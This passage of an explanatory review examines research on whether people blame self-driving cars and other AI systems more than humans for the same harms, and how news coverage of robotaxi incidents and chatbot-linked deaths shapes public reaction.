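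That correlation doesn't show that seeing a mind in the AI caused the difference, so Joo next varied how the stories described the AI. Some participants read about a plain computer program. Others read about an AI called "Tay", described as a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking and has a dog. This time participants could blame everybody as much as they liked. They blamed Tay about 0.7 points more than the plain program on a seven-point scale, but they didn't blame the company or anyone else less.

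In the last study, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and again had to make the shares add up to 100%. Giving the AI a name and a personality raised its share (d = 0.35) and lowered the company's (d = −0.34).

The evidence that a human-like AI attracts more blame is stronger than the evidence that it reduces blame on the company. The company's share fell only when participants had a fixed amount of blame to divide, so any extra blame for the AI had to come from someone else's share. Joo also used one-tailed tests in the last study, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The results were barely significant (p = .04 and .045) and would not have been significant in the more usual two-tailed test. In all three studies, the company still got more blame than the AI.

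### Sacrificial dilemmas

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone has to decide whether to let one person die to save others. Like the Düsseldorf experiment, studies of these dilemmas are of limited use for understanding accidents, and their results conflict. When Hidalgo and colleagues asked about a runaway mine train, participants gave a human repairman 45 points of blame and a robot 37, averaged over both possible choices. But *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (Hedrih, 2023) reports that Chinese students blamed an AI more than a person in a similar trolley dilemma. When the choice was whether to push someone off a footbridge, they blamed the two equally.

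People's judgments also depend on which choice the lifesaver makes. Sundvall and colleagues described a lifeguard who could rescue an innocent fisherman or the two drunk motorboaters who had crashed into him. Participants thought worse of a robot lifeguard, but not a human one, for saving the motorboaters instead of the fisherman.

### Results by domain

| Domain | Whom people judge more harshly | Strength of the evidence |
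|---|---|---|
| Road crashes with one driver | The machine, slightly | Fairly strong, though few experiments involve a death |
| Disasters and mistaken police killings | The machine | Moderate: several stories, but one research team and only American participants |
| Discrimination | The human | Strong: two research teams and participants in several countries |
| The same medical error by a doctor or an AI | The AI in interviews, but neither consistently in experiments | Weak |
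| A doctor who goes against an AI's advice | The doctor, compared with one who follows it | Fairly strong: similar results in the US and Germany |
| Military strikes | The human, for disobeying an order to strike | Weak, and not a test of blame for civilian deaths |
| Deliberate harm by an AI agent | The human, when both do the same thing | Moderate: large differences, but one research team and only financial harm |
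| Suicides linked to chatbots | Unclear | Indirect: experiments on hacking and other wrongdoing by AI |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | Depends on the dilemma and the choice | Many experiments, with conflicting results |

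## Why might people judge a machine differently?

No single explanation fits all of these results. Beliefs about what computers and people are good at can explain some of the differences in blame for crashes, while beliefs about intention help explain why people are often harsher on a human who does harm deliberately. People also look for someone they can hold responsible for a death, and they often choose the company that made the machine. Researchers have tested most of these ideas only with invented stories.

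### Expected ability

People are more likely to blame a driver for an accident if they think the driver should have been able to avoid it. Many people believe computers react faster than humans. So if a self-driving car hits a child who runs into the road, they may find the crash less excusable than if a person had been driving.

Beliefs about ability can also make people judge the human more harshly. Suppose people think that when a child runs into the road without warning, a computer would avoid the child 95% of the time and a human driver 70%. Hitting the child is then a more surprising failure for the computer. But suppose they also think that when someone gets off a bus, a human would realise 95% of the time that the person might cross the road, and a computer only 70%. If the car hits the passenger, the human's failure looks worse.

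The best test of this idea is the second Cardiff experiment, because Zhang and colleagues predicted the reversal before they ran it. In one pair of stories, two pedestrians at the roadside were either quarrelling fiercely or chatting pleasantly when one stepped in front of the car. A human driver might guess that people who are quarrelling could do something rash. Across the four pairs, participants tended to blame the human driver more when there was a warning like this and the computer more when there wasn't.

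The effect was small, with an η² of 0.02 (by a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small and 0.06 is medium). The researchers measured only blame and trust, not what participants thought each driver could do, so we can only infer that beliefs about ability caused the shift.

The results from Franklin and colleagues are harder to explain by expected ability alone. Their participants rated the same situations as harder for a machine than for a person, so they should have blamed the machine less, but they blamed it more. Zhang and colleagues reply that "difficulty" is too crude a measure because it combines unfamiliar roads, heavy traffic and poor visibility, and people may think computers cope well with some of these and badly with others. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why participants blamed the machine more in situations they considered harder for it.

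People may blame machines more because they guess that a machine could have prevented the crash. If so, telling them whether it could have should shrink the gap in blame. The gap disappeared when Stojilović and colleagues told people about foresight and ability, but they also told them about intention and effort, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

Expected ability also doesn't explain why the judges Rachlinski and Wistrich tested tended to award more money for the same injuries when a taxi was driving itself. The taxi company had already accepted full liability, so the judges didn't have to decide whether the taxi should have avoided the crash.

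### What the machine could have done

After an accident, people often imagine how it could have gone differently, and they tend to focus on whatever was unusual about it. If a driver runs a red light and hits another car, most people will imagine the driver stopping at the light. But if the other car is a robotaxi, they may also wonder whether it could have braked sooner or swerved, which might never occur to them about an ordinary car in the same situation.

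Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments on crashes in which the self-driving car was not at fault. The vehicle that was not at fault stood out more to participants when it was self-driving, and they were then more inclined to consider how it might have avoided the crash. Participants also held the self-driving car's maker more liable than they held a human driver, or the maker of a human-driven car, in the same position.

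Consistent with this explanation, Liu, Du and Xu had earlier found that people held an automated system more responsible than a human driver even for crashes that somebody else had caused. Expected ability could also explain this result if people think a computer should be able to avoid such crashes. The two explanations are difficult to separate because someone who thinks "it could have swerved" must both think about the car and believe that it was able to swerve.

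This explanation differs because it depends on attention. If it is right, people should judge a machine and a human more equally when something makes them think equally hard about both. This may be why Meier and colleagues found no double standard when participants rated both in the same story.

To blame a machine, people also have to believe that it could have acted differently by itself. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes a study in which 164 people read about workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. When participants learned that the human was operating the robot, they usually blamed the human. They were likely to blame the robot only if they believed it was autonomous.

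It can be fair to ask what a car could have done differently even when it wasn't at fault. A careful driver slows down where children might run out, even though the law might excuse a driver who didn't. After a Waymo hit and injured a child, Koopman warned in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the public was unlikely to sympathise with a company that blamed the child or a parent.

People apply a double standard when they ask whether a machine could have avoided a crash but don't ask the same about a human driver. A driver hit from behind at a red light could perhaps have noticed the speeding car in his mirror and pulled out of the way, but few people would blame him for not doing so.

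### Mind and intention

Psychologists often divide the mind, as others perceive it, into agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel things such as pain and pleasure). Ladak and colleagues found that people credit AI systems with low to moderate agency and very little experience, judging ChatGPT to be about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

A machine's lack of a mind could reduce blame or increase it. If a machine has no intentions, it can't have meant any harm, so people should blame it less. But if it has no feelings, people may not sympathise with it as they would with a shaken driver who made a mistake, and they may be less willing to accept excuses for it.

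The evidence about intention is fairly strong. In Bigman and colleagues' experiments on discrimination, the belief that an algorithm was less prejudiced than a person accounted for almost all of the difference in outrage. An explanation based on intention also fits the results on hacking, where people blamed a human more than an AI for the same deliberate act. Ladak and colleagues describe a similar result by Monroe and colleagues, who asked people how much they blamed different agents for breaking various norms. People blamed an ordinary human and a cyborg the most. They blamed an advanced robot less, but its score was still close to the middle of the scale.

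Yochanan Bigman and other researchers have argued that people will be more likely to hold a robot responsible if it seems to have certain mental capacities, Medical Xpress (2019) reports. The ratings collected by Ladak and colleagues only partly support this. Across the 14 AI systems, those that seemed to have more of a mind tended to get higher ratings for moral responsibility, but the two rankings differed. Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, ranked highest for planning and self-control but relatively low for moral responsibility. The Tesla ranked highest for moral responsibility, possibly because a car can kill someone, while a program that plays a board game can't do much harm.

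Perceived freedom might also explain why people blame the human more when a human and a machine share control of a car and both make mistakes. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, an article by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development about the experiments by Awad and colleagues, calls the reason an open question but suggests that people may not see the machine as a free agent. If so, the human would seem to be the only one who chose how to act.

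There is less evidence about the role of sympathy. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that we use empathy to forgive human error, but can only forgive somebody who could have acted differently and can be held responsible. To Slotkin, a machine's error looks more like bad code or a bad corporate decision. Slotkin is a neurosurgeon who has seen how patients react when care goes wrong, but the essay doesn't test the idea.

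A more direct test would give the human and the machine the same excuse. Rachlinski and Wistrich came close to this with their story about a flash of light that dazzles a taxi's driver or its sensors. The judges still assigned the company more of the fault when the taxi was driving itself. We would expect this if people find it easier to excuse a dazzled driver because most of them have been dazzled themselves. But the judges may have thought that a sensor should cope with glare, which is a belief about ability, not sympathy.

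Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, looked at drivers who have a good reason to do something risky. A driver might, for example, mount the kerb to let an ambulance through heavy traffic. In stories about avoiding a danger or keeping traffic moving, participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same illegal manoeuvre. When the manoeuvre was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was.

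People may give a human driver credit for trying to help the patient in the ambulance, but not a car, because they don't think it cares about the patient. They may also believe that machines should always obey the law. The researchers suggest that when a manoeuvre is legal, people pay less attention to whether it was justified and more to how well the driver carried it out. How capable they expect the driver to be would then matter again.

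### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

People sometimes stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants could earn money by accurately forecasting things such as how well business students would do, and had to choose whether to rely on an algorithm or a person. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

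Later experiments found that people don't always dislike algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. People's attitudes seem to depend a lot on whether they have seen the algorithm fail and whether they have any control over it.

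Slotkin describes a Waymo ride he took in San Francisco in January 2026, a month after he argued in *The New York Times* that resistance to self-driving cars was causing deaths. The car stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there after the light turned green. It had done what it was supposed to do, but he found it hard not to feel that it was broken.

Slotkin also reports that confidence in self-driving cars is much higher among people who have ridden in them than among people who haven't. This may suggest that seeing small mistakes doesn't always put people off, since riders see more of them. But people who already trust the cars are also more likely to ride in them.

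Algorithm aversion explains trust and use, but it doesn't easily explain blame. In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted self-driving cars and how likely they were to use one, then compared the answers with later ratings.

| Type of driver | Correlation of earlier attitudes with blame | Correlation of earlier attitudes with trust after the incident |
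|---|---|---|
| Computer | −0.05 to 0.13 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Human | 0.00 to 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.29 |

People who distrusted self-driving cars at the start still distrusted the computer after the incident, but they didn't blame it any more than other people did. This is evidence against the idea that general suspicion of the technology causes the extra blame. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers measured attitudes with only two questions and had only 103 people in each group.

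Participants' opinions of human drivers in general did little to predict how much they would trust the driver after the crash. They seem to have judged the human driver mostly on what he did, but the computer largely on what they already thought of self-driving cars. This would also explain why they trusted the computer less even after crashes for which they blamed the human driver more.

### Somebody to answer for the harm

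A car can't apologise, pay compensation or go to prison, so after a death people may look for somebody who can. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes this problem in philosophical terms, but members of the public raise it too. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes public comments about robotaxis in San Francisco. "There is no punishment for an AV killing someone," one person wrote, adding that a drunk driver would at least be charged with a crime. Another asked whom to exchange phone numbers with after a collision.

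These comments are valuable because they are about real cars on the commenters' own streets. But people who write to complain about robotaxis aren't typical of the public, and some exaggerated. Companies can face consequences. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after one of its cars dragged a woman along the road, though Slotkin explains that prosecutors charged the company over its false report of the crash, not over her injuries.

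If people are looking for someone answerable, we would expect them to blame the machine less and a person or company more, especially when the harm is serious. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes an experiment with 513 people in which Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer found something like this. A human, an AI or a corporation made a decision that put others at risk. In one story, according to Ladak and colleagues, the decision was to use a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. When the decision caused harm, participants blamed the AI less than the human or the corporation.

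Participants were also less willing to blame the AI when the outcome was bad than when it was neutral. This is strange, because people usually blame someone more when the outcome is worse. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people are relaxed about which agents they blame when nobody gets hurt, but that when somebody does, they become stricter about whether an agent really intended anything and look for a human who did.

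Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found a similar pattern with a much simpler kind of AI. They asked 746 people about a driver whose AI assistant gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Another 194 people read about a crash in a car with a warning system that didn't use AI. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The table shows how much the ratings changed when the warning system was active instead of inactive.

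| Warning system and outcome | Driver | Warning system |
|---|---|---|
| AI, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Not AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

The active AI's rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver didn't (d = 1.64), while the driver's rating was almost the same either way. Ratings of blame and praise followed a similar pattern, so the AI got much more credit than blame.

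Longin and colleagues mention several possible reasons. One is that people generally give advisers, even human ones, more credit for good results than blame for bad ones. Another is that people don't think the AI intended anything. A simpler reason to blame the AI less is that it did its job. It gave a warning in both stories, which differed in whether the driver avoided the crash. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people would judge an AI that gave a false warning or none at all.

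After a crash, participants rated the AI as more responsible if it had been active. They didn't do the same for an ordinary warning system, although they said that both were just tools. It made no difference whether the AI spoke or made the wheel vibrate, so a human-like voice can't be the reason. Longin and colleagues conclude that drivers share responsibility only with AI. The drivers' ratings support this less clearly, because they fell with the ordinary system too, by 17 points, though the researchers couldn't distinguish that drop from chance in their main analysis.

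Other experiments contradict the idea that people blame a machine less when the harm is worse. Manoli and colleagues describe a study by Hong in which 248 people read about car accidents that the victim either survived or died in. Participants blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver in both cases, and they assigned more blame when the accident was more severe. In Cardiff, too, participants blamed the computer more than the human only when there was an accident. Pöllänen and colleagues found that whether a pedestrian died made little difference to how much people blamed anyone except the government.

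The findings may disagree partly because of whom participants were asked about. Zhang and colleagues asked about the computer and about third parties such as the pedestrian, the bus driver and the managers of a national park. Participants who were angry with the car's maker may have blamed the computer. The scenarios also differ, because using a fertiliser is a deliberate choice, so intention matters more in judging it than in judging a failure to brake.

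The evidence that people blame the maker is much stronger. Stojilović and colleagues and Pöllänen and colleagues both found that people blamed the company far more when a car was driving itself. But when participants could blame everybody as much as they liked, they often blamed the company more without blaming the machine any less.

People looking for someone to blame may also choose the wrong person. Zhai and colleagues found that people held the passenger of a robotaxi more responsible than the passenger of an ordinary taxi, although neither was driving. It makes more sense to blame companies, because they design the cars and can pay damages. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) examined earlier lawsuits over vehicle defects and concluded that manufacturers are right to worry about liability.

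### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations are easiest to tell apart in situations where they make different predictions.

| Situation | What the explanations predict | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| A human and an AI do the same deliberate harm | Intention: less blame for the AI. Expected ability: no reason to blame it less | Less blame for the AI |
| There was a warning that a human should have noticed | Expected ability: more blame for the human. Attention to the unusual driver: more for the machine | More blame for the human, but only slightly |
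| Another driver was at fault | Attention to the unusual driver: extra blame for the machine or its maker. Algorithm aversion: none, because the machine made no mistake | Extra blame |
| The person judging already distrusts the technology | Algorithm aversion: more blame for the machine. Expected ability: less, if distrust means expecting little of it | No clear link |
| The harm is worse | Search for someone answerable: less blame for the machine. Thinking about what it could have done: more | Conflicting results |

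Intention is the best supported explanation in these comparisons, but it mainly explains judgments of deliberate harm and discrimination, not of most crashes. For crashes, expected ability is the only explanation that predicted a reversal that was later found. It can't be the full explanation, though, because people blamed machines more even in situations they thought were harder for machines. Attention to what an unusual driver could have done might explain the extra blame.

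Algorithm aversion is the weakest explanation of blame, but researchers have tested it the most realistically, because Dietvorst's participants made choices that affected their earnings. They were choosing between forecasts, though, and nobody's life was at stake. The experiments on expected ability, intention, sympathy and what a machine could have done all used stories. Outside these stories, public comments and the Tempe case give some support to the idea that people look for someone answerable, but neither can show how people would have reacted to a human driver in the same crash.

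Cities where robotaxis are common could provide a better test. If people blame self-driving cars more than human drivers because the cars are unusual, the gap should be smaller in San Francisco or Phoenix than in cities without robotaxis, and it should shrink as people get used to them. If people blame the cars more because they expect more of them, the gap might stay the same or grow as the cars' safety record becomes better known.

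## Which deadly accidents become news?

Journalists give far more attention to rare and dramatic deaths than to common ones, so a death involving a robotaxi is probably more likely to make national news than an ordinary road death. But the main studies of news coverage don't count robotaxi deaths separately, so they can't show how large the difference is. Coverage matters because people can only blame a car for a crash they have heard about, and the crashes they remember best can shape how dangerous they think the technology is.

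### Events that come to mind easily

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, participants listened to a list of either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. About four in five participants wrongly thought the list had more women when the women were more famous, or more men when the men were.

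The shortcut often works, because we usually remember common things more easily than rare ones. It goes wrong when examples are memorable for some other reason, such as fame or a shocking video.

In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur. Participants tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. They also exaggerated the frequency of certain causes, possibly because these were easier to remember or imagine, and couldn't correct for this even when told to.

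It is less clear that news coverage makes people misjudge risks. The Technical University of Munich's *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought* describes a study in which people didn't overestimate how often dramatic causes of death occur, even though the media overreported them. Their sense of risk depended more on deaths among people they knew than on media coverage. They may still have relied on examples that came to mind, but drawn them from their own lives.

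That finding may not apply to robotaxis. Most people know someone who has been hurt in an ordinary car crash, but hardly anyone knows someone who died in a robotaxi crash. The news probably has more influence on what people believe when they have no experience of their own.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and warning signs

Some risks alarm people more than others that kill just as many. *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article by the psychologist Paul Slovic, described two groups of characteristics that help explain why. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and capable of causing a catastrophe. They also worry about hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

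A robotaxi is unfamiliar to most people, and its passengers can't control the driving. But a single crash is unlikely to kill more than a few people, so robotaxis may cause less dread than nuclear reactors. Slovic's ratings were made before robotaxis existed, so they can't confirm this.

Slovic also argued that an accident can have "signal value", meaning that people treat it as information about what may happen next. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, gives the example of a train wreck, which may kill many people but cause little public alarm because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control.

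Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. They considered it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released, but the accident led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power.

Reacting to signal value can be rational. If a drunk driver kills a pedestrian, we learn almost nothing new about drunk drivers. But after Elaine Herzberg's death, investigators discovered that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, which was true of every Uber test car running the same software.

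### From an accident to a public reaction

Kasperson and colleagues asked why accidents that experts consider minor sometimes cause a large public reaction. They compare society to a stereo receiver that makes some signals louder and others quieter. Scientists, companies, journalists, activists and friends pass on some information about a risk and leave out the rest. People then interpret what they hear, discuss it with others and decide whether to act.

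The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis blocked intersections, can illustrate these steps. The details come from Slotkin's essay.

| Step | What happened in San Francisco |
|---|---|
| An event occurs | Traffic lights fail and some robotaxis stop at dark intersections |
| People pass on part of the information | Videos of the stopped cars spread on social media |
| Others interpret it | Some safety experts call it a warning that the cars aren't ready |
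| Somebody responds | A member of the city's governing board calls for a hearing |

Kasperson and colleagues expect public reaction to grow when coverage is heavy or dramatic, when experts disagree in public, or when the subject has powerful associations, as nuclear energy has with mushroom clouds. Heavy coverage can increase fear even if it is accurate, partly because it reminds people of earlier accidents.

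The effects can also spread to people who had nothing to do with the original event. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it, although French cheesemakers had at first expected to benefit. A reaction can also create new dangers. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although shutdowns and restarts are the riskiest parts of running a reactor.

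Society can also play down a risk. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of smoking, radon (a radioactive gas that can build up inside houses) and driving without a seat belt. Society probably plays down ordinary car crashes too, since most drivers have made thousands of journeys without being hurt.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people amplify risks as they talk to one another. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a topic and had them pass it along a chain, with each person writing a message for the next. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially for topics that people dread. Showing people the original information again did little to correct this. If stories about robotaxis spread in the same way, Waymo may find it hard to calm people by publishing its safety record.

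The weakness of the social amplification of risk framework is that it can explain almost any reaction after the fact. An outcry over a robotaxi death can be explained as society amplifying the risk, and a muted response as society playing it down. Kasperson and colleagues admit that the framework is not a full theory and might never predict specific reactions.

They also reject the idea that there is a "true" risk that the public distorts, because people reasonably care about things other than the number of deaths, such as fairness and whether they chose to take the risk. That is a good reason not to dismiss every strong reaction as a mistake. But someone who thinks Waymo's cars injure people more often per mile than human drivers do is wrong, even if their other concerns are reasonable.

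### Coverage compared with deaths

The simplest way to measure how much attention a cause of death gets is to divide the number of news stories about it by the number of deaths:

stories per death = number of stories / number of deaths

Isch, in *Death in the news*, compared coverage of 14 causes of death in the United States with how many people died from each. The data cover 823,406 articles from major news outlets between 1999 and 2020, as Gardiner and Allan explain in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, so

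1 article / 323 deaths ≈ 0.003 articles per death

There were 0.33 articles per death from homicide and 36 per death from terrorism. By this measure, a homicide got about 100 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease, and a death from terrorism got nearly 12,000 times as much.

Isch also found that newspapers wrote more about a cause of death in months when it killed more people, but changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

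Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with coverage of those causes by *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of these deaths but 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. The three outlets' coverage was similar despite their different politics.

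The figures for terrorism are the least reliable. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* found that terrorism received over 18,000 times as much coverage in *The New York Times* as its share of deaths would suggest. But it counted only deaths in the United States, where terrorism killed 16 people in 2023, while its count of articles included coverage of terrorism in foreign conflicts (Acisu, 2025). Hamas attacked Israel in October of that year, so a lot of the coverage was probably about deaths that the comparison leaves out.

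Accidents are an exception to the general pattern. They caused 7.8% of the deaths in the comparison and received 9.7% of the coverage in *The New York Times*, about 1.2 times their share of deaths. But this category combines car crashes with plane crashes, house fires and drownings, so heavy coverage of plane crashes could offset light coverage of car crashes.

Other evidence suggests that the media don't ignore road deaths as a whole. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) found an average of about 980,000 mentions of motor vehicles a year in a large news database. Tobacco had about 170,000, although it caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017. Newspapers may cover car crashes regularly but give most individual deaths little space.

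Counting articles gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a short report. It can also include articles that mention a disease but aren't about anyone who died from it. To include fewer of these, Acisu counted only articles that mentioned a cause of death several times. The results were similar across a larger collection of more than 200 American news sources.

Journalists prefer to cover rare deaths because common ones are repetitive. Our World in Data points out that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same each morning. A story about an unusual death can show the victim's name, face and life, which makes readers want to click on it. Editors could run fewer of these stories, but they need readers to stay in business.

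People who see more coverage of a danger often fear it more. In a survey cited by Our World in Data, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely followed it. This doesn't prove that the news caused the fear, because people who already worry about crime, or live where there is more of it, may follow crime news more.

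### Counting robotaxi crashes

The results from Isch and Our World in Data make it likely that a robotaxi death gets more coverage than an ordinary road death. They don't show how much more, because neither source separates crashes involving self-driving cars from other crashes.

Dividing the number of articles about robotaxi deaths by the number of deaths wouldn't fairly measure how much coverage each death gets. Waymo's cars have been involved in so few fatal crashes that one famous case could determine the result. Many of the articles would also be about lawsuits, regulation or the company's plans rather than the crash.

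It would be better to compare similar crashes, such as the fatal one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other vehicles at a red light. Researchers could look for another crash in the city in which a speeding driver hit waiting cars, none of them a robotaxi, and killed someone. They could then count the stories about each crash in the same newspapers over the same number of days. They would probably have to include nonfatal injury crashes to get a large enough sample.

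Even that comparison would have to account for novelty, because the San Francisco crash was reportedly the country's first fatal crash involving a driverless car. If coverage of later crashes fell quickly, journalists might have been reacting to something new rather than treating machines differently from human drivers.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dead traffic lights as four-way stops, as programmed. They sometimes also sent requests for the company's remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and these arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Some cars waited at the intersections with their hazard lights flashing while human drivers honked and drove around them.

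Slotkin contrasts the attention this received with the roughly 115 people who die on an average day in the United States in crashes with human drivers. (The 2025 total averages about 100 a day.) Waymo later reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections during the power cut without crashing or injuring anyone.

The contrast is weak evidence of a double standard because the story was about blocked streets during an emergency, not deaths, and because many cars in one fleet had failed in the same way on the same night. If dozens of human taxi drivers had stopped at dark intersections and waited for instructions from head office, that would surely have been news too.

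Slotkin's complaint about what the coverage left out is more convincing. A reader who saw only the videos would not have known how many intersections the cars had crossed safely. The same report could easily have included both what the videos showed and the number of safe crossings, though Waymo's figure came out only later.

### KitKat

In October 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco hit and killed KitKat, a popular neighbourhood cat. The death caused an outcry, and some people called for tighter regulation, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A week later another Waymo hit a small unleashed dog, which also made the news.

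KitKat's death is a poor test of whether people react more strongly to deaths caused by machines, because he was already well known. Few of the cats that human drivers kill make the news outside the neighbourhood, but many people would have been upset with a human driver who killed KitKat. We don't know how large that outcry would have been.

KitKat had a name and a following, which made his death easier to remember than a statistic. Reports of new accidents can also repeat earlier ones. The KQED article is mainly about a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but it also mentions KitKat, the dog, a car that stopped on a teenager's foot in Arizona, the power cut and school buses in Austin. This is useful background, but a reader may remember a series of failures without knowing how many miles the cars drove between them.

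The same article includes information in Waymo's favour. The car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child. Using a model it says is peer-reviewed, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

### Why a rare failure may deserve attention

Journalists have a good reason to cover some robotaxi failures more than similar failures by human drivers, because every car in a fleet may have the same fault. If a software fault killed one person for every 10 million miles of driving, Waymo's fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, would kill someone about every two and a half weeks until the company fixed the fault. One person with an equally dangerous habit who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years, on average, to kill someone.

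An early report about such a fault could save lives, especially if the company had missed it or was slow to act. This argument applies much less to a crash in which another driver hit a robotaxi stopped at a red light, because we learn little about the software from it.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, points out that a single fleet also has an advantage. "The fleet learns as it scales," he told KQED, so a company can send out a correction and the cars shouldn't repeat the mistake. If he is right, a fault deserves a lot of attention when first discovered and less once the company has shown its correction works.

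The Austin school district listed 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Riggs looked into the incidents and said that Waymo wasn't entirely at fault in all of them, and that reports treated different situations as if they were the same. The 19 cases look like one repeated mistake, but a journalist has to examine them individually to find out whether they share a fault.

Crashes involving human drivers can also result from shared faults. Millions of people speed or look at their phones while driving, and several deaths at the same junction may mean the road is badly designed. Reporters who treat each of those deaths as an isolated tragedy can miss a problem that a city could fix. So the argument about shared faults supports careful coverage of robotaxis, but it doesn't justify neglecting ordinary crashes.

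By the same reasoning, KitKat's death would deserve wide coverage if it had revealed that Waymo's cars can't detect something small close to their wheels, since they might then fail to detect a child. Many people loved him, which is a reason for a local story but isn't evidence of whether the cars are dangerous.

### Early deaths linked to chatbots

Tuovinen found only two suicides that people suspected a chatbot had caused, but several families have since sued OpenAI. The increase may be due partly to more deaths or more people using chatbots, and partly to journalists and families paying more attention. We can't tell from the number of reports how much each contributed.

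Early cases might have attracted less notice for several reasons. A robotaxi crash happens on a public street, often in front of witnesses with phones, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is private, and the family may find it only weeks later, if at all. Suicide also usually has many causes, so an editor might hesitate to print a claim that software was responsible. Many newsrooms follow guidelines that discourage prominent or detailed coverage of suicide, because such coverage can lead to further deaths.

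Lawsuits remove some of these obstacles by giving journalists a named family, a company to ask for comment and often transcripts to quote. After a few cases, reporters can also write about a pattern, and other families may look through a relative's messages or contact a lawyer. This would fit Kasperson and colleagues' account, in which each report makes people more alert to the next. But it is only a guess about chatbots, and testing it would require comparing how much coverage early and later deaths received.

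Academics also seem to have paid little attention at first. In March 2025 Tuovinen searched for papers on AI, ethics and death and found 15 about machines that harm people, such as weapons and self-driving cars, but only two about virtual companions. One of the two discussed whether companions could relieve loneliness, and the other looked at the grief people feel when they lose one. The search may have missed papers that used the word "suicide" but not "death". Even so, researchers had written far more about how a self-driving car should choose whom to kill, a situation that almost never arises, than about what a chatbot might say to someone considering suicide.

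## Does the wording of a report change whom readers blame?

In reports of ordinary car crashes, wording changes whom readers blame, though usually not by much. Naming the driver instead of the car shifts a few percentage points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver, and adding facts about the street has a larger effect. Researchers use the term "framing" for the choice of words and context that suggests to readers how to understand an event. Much less evidence exists about framing in reports of crashes in which a machine was driving.

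### One crash, three articles

In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues gave 999 people one of three versions of a news article about a crash involving a pedestrian. One version focused on the pedestrian, another on the driver, and a third presented the crash as part of a wider problem. People who read the driver-focused version blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more. Those who read about the wider problem were more likely to support improving the roads.

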